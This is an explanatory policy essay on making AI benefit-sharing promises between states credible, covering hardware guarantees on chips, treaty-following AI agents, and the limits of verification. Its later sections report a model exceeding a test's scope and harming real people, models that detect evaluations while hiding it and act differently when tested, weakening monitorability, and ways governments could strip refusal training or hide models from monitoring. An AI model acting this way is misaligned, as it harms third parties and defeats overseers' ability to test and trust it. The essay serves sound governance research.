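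A country with a small AI programme can also keep some leverage by freezing the programme instead of closing it. It would stop training large models but keep its chips and a core of engineers. In the worked example, the recipient gives up 2 for a promised payment of 5, so it needs a 40% chance of payment. Suppose it could restart the programme after a default and recover 1.5 of the 2. It would then lose only 0.5 if the leader defaulted and still gain 3 if the leader paid, so a chance of about 14% would be enough.

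The leader gets less from a frozen programme than from a permanent concession, and will probably offer less for it. It may also want inspectors to check that the country's engineers are only maintaining old models, and the country would have to let the inspectors in. But if the leader can't offer a deposit or shares, a freeze may be the most it can get, because a careful minister would not agree to anything more permanent on trust.

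## Building the promise into chips and AI models

A future government could still seize a deposit, tax foreign shareholders or outvote its partners in a joint project. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to build a commitment into the technology itself, so that a chip or an AI model would prevent a government from breaking it. Most of what they propose does not exist yet.

### A sealed unit around the chip

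*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through it. It could count the calculations used to train a model, record which data the chip used, and sign a statement that outsiders could verify. The statement could be as simple as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation", which reveals no trade secrets. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

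The guarantee processor could also stop the chip from doing work that broke an agreed rule. This would allow a form of access that third countries can't get today. An American developer could encrypt a model so that only certain chips in Kenya could run it. Kenyans could then use the model privately, and the developer would know that they could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues call this "irrevocable private black box access". The keys would be inside chips that Kenya held, so the developer could not end access by withholding them. A leading state might accept this for a model it considered too dangerous to publish, though Kenya would still have no claim on the next model.

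No chip can enforce a share of profits, because the guarantee processor has access to computations but not to bank accounts. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the processor often could not identify who really benefits from a piece of work. It might, however, be able to enforce a share of computing time. For example, the chips in an American data centre could carry a rule that blocked other work each day until the recipients' jobs had received 5% of capacity. The amount recipients received would grow with the leader's computing power, but only if the leader kept installing chips that carried the rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a rule that states must share access to leading models, and judges that enforcement would more likely come from outside the chips.

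### Who can change the rules

The power to change a chip's rules could belong to its owner alone, or to a large group of states acting together. Petrie and colleagues describe an option in between, called a binding commitment, in which the owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot remove it early. The owner could also promise to renew each commitment well before it expired. If the leading state had to renew a year ahead, a recipient would get a year's warning before the promise lapsed, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June.

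The same hardware could also be used to cut off access. To fix security flaws, the guarantee processor might require a firmware update every three months and block the chip without one. If only the United States could approve updates, it could shut down Kenya's chips by withholding one, so access promised as irrevocable would be guaranteed for only three months at a time. Kenya would want any one of several governments to be able to approve an update, or a basic set of permitted uses that continued when the updates stopped. Petrie and colleagues compare such a set to a bill of rights, but warn that it would be hard to force users to update it, so a mistake in it might be permanent.

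The leader's own chips are harder to bind, because a state that makes chips can gradually leave the arrangement by making new ones without the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which the major powers would stay anyway. It assumes that others would notice a defection soon enough to keep the defector's chance of winning an AI race from exceeding 75%, that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

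If losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing, defecting is worth roughly 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01, almost the same as staying in, which is worth 1. If the leader is certain to win, defecting is worth 1.35, so the leader should leave. The arrangement therefore has the power shift problem too, since it binds the leader least when its lead is largest.

### How long the hardware would take

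Petrie and colleagues thought in 2025 that the technology could take several years to develop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading chip designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started now, this would be complete between 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data centres. Replacing a server's network card with a secure one would be quicker, and changing the firmware on existing chips would be quicker still, but an attacker could bypass either more easily.

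The hardware mechanisms that matter most for treaties were still at an early stage this year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The least mature include chips that reliably count their own computations and chips that enforce limits. Ansari adds that these schemes depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not remain true for much longer than the research would take.

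Location tracking is much further along. Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where its chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Congress is considering a Chip Security Act, which may become part of this year's defence bill. The March version would require exported chips to have some means of detecting diversion within a year of enactment (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). An industry association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026).

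This progress helps the leading state check on recipients but gives recipients no way to check on it, the same imbalance as in the nuclear bargain. Petrie and colleagues hope export controls will lead to funding for security features that governments can later reuse to verify treaties. That is possible, but a leading state that already had the checks it wanted would have less reason to pay for checks on itself.

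### AI agents that follow treaties

AI developers write documents, often called model specs or constitutions, that describe how they want a model to behave, and train the model to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents for American models. They think this would be a useful signal even if officials could easily get around it, and a stronger one if official procedures made the clause hard to delete.

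*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A government's agents would obey its instructions except where an action would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find and interpret the relevant clauses, consulting the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if the chance was higher than the treaty allowed. Maas and Olasunkanmi name benefit sharing as one use, and think such agents might make a promise to share future gains nearly irrevocable.

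If a president ordered an agent to cut off Kenya's access to a model, and a treaty guaranteed that access, the agent would refuse. Refusal would do less to prevent a missed payment, because a government can default without giving any order. The treaty could address this by forbidding agents to make any other payment from a national AI fund until they had paid the foreign share. A government that wanted to stop paying foreigners would then also have to stop paying its own citizens, or take the whole fund away from its agents.

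The promise would also have to be precise, because an agent bound by a duty as vague as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would hardly ever find a breach.

Officials could bypass the agents and do the work themselves. But human officials already protect treaties to some extent, because some refuse unlawful orders or leak to the press, and others worry about prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that an AI agent with no legal limits would have little reason to do any of this. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. As governments hand more work to AI, they may need treaty-following agents just to keep their promises as credible as they are now.

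### Ways around the rule

The leading state, or a company under its authority, holds the model's weights. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. A government ready to break the treaty would have that training undone first. Secure chips that ran only an approved version of the model could prevent this, but the promise would then depend on hardware that is years away.

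The government could also leave the treaty-following model alone and give the forbidden task to another model hidden from other countries. To rule this out, other countries would have to know what nearly all the world's large groups of AI chips were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the computing capacity needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first part of any such scheme to fail.

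They report that the research group Epoch AI located data centres with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A leading state could also run a secret model in a publicly known data centre.

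Even an honest government will replace its models, and it could drop the rule each time. Anthropic moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within about five months. At two replacements a year, the rule behind a promise due in ten years has to survive twenty replacements. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 36% chance of surviving all twenty. Patell and Guest consider training each model to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and engineers could still build the successor with a different model's help.

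### Whether the training works

A rule can also fail when the government is sincere, because training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers intend. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

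*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5.

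This was a hacking exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent that handled aid payments would go wrong. But it casts doubt on any inspection that relies on asking the model questions. A model might explain a treaty accurately to a visiting Kenyan official and then breach it during a long task, after wrongly concluding that the case was not real.

Watching how a model behaves in realistic tests would be better than asking it, but models increasingly recognise the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes results from the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has since looked for the same awareness in Mythos 5.2, using tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of its audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape something the model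 chose to do, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company says little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An inspector therefore can't assume that a model which obeys a treaty in a test would also obey it in real use.

Another option is to monitor the model as it works, often with a second AI that reads the first one's actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

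### What a third country could check today

Outsiders currently see only what the developer lets them see. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, they worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. A foreign government that wanted to inspect a model with military uses would probably get worse terms. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned in May that without deeper access governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims. Governments would have the same trouble verifying a claim that a model follows a treaty.

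| Claim | Can a third country check it now? |
| --- | --- |
| A downloaded open model will keep running | Yes, by running it offline |
| The published behaviour document contains the promise | Yes, by reading it |
| Chips in the country need no outside permission | Partly, by disconnecting them for some months |
| Inspectors are testing the model they were told about | Perhaps soon, as prototypes exist |
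| The leader's agents use that same model | No, this needs secure chips |
| The leader has no undisclosed model | No, this needs monitoring of nearly all large-scale computing |
| The next model will keep the rule | No known method |

The offline test is cheap, and any country that receives a sealed or encrypted system should insist on it. A six-month test would catch a chip that needs a new licence every three months, because the chip would stop working, but it would miss a licence that lasted a year. The country should therefore also ask to see the firmware's source code and have independent engineers compare it with the firmware on sample chips. A small country could share the cost of the engineers with others that had bought the same hardware.

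### Rules that nobody can repair

Making a rule impossible to remove also makes it impossible to correct. Patell and Guest warn that a method for permanently building respect for sovereignty into every future model could also build in badly chosen or malicious principles. The method would also conflict with AI safety, because researchers want to be able to change a model's goals when they discover a problem with them.

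Irrevocable access has a similar danger. A model that seems harmless when the two countries sign may turn out years later to be useful for attacks, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. The access would also pass to whoever controlled the chips, including a junta that had overthrown the government that signed. And if a recipient had accepted strict limits on its own AI programme, perhaps under pressure, its later governments might be unable to renegotiate them.

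A leading state and its partners could reduce these risks by fixing the rules for a limited term and allowing changes only if the leader and most of the recipients agreed. They could also make access to older or narrower models permanent, such as one that helps nurses read X-rays. The leading state would risk little by guaranteeing this access, and a health ministry could safely build a service around such a model once the chips had passed the offline test.
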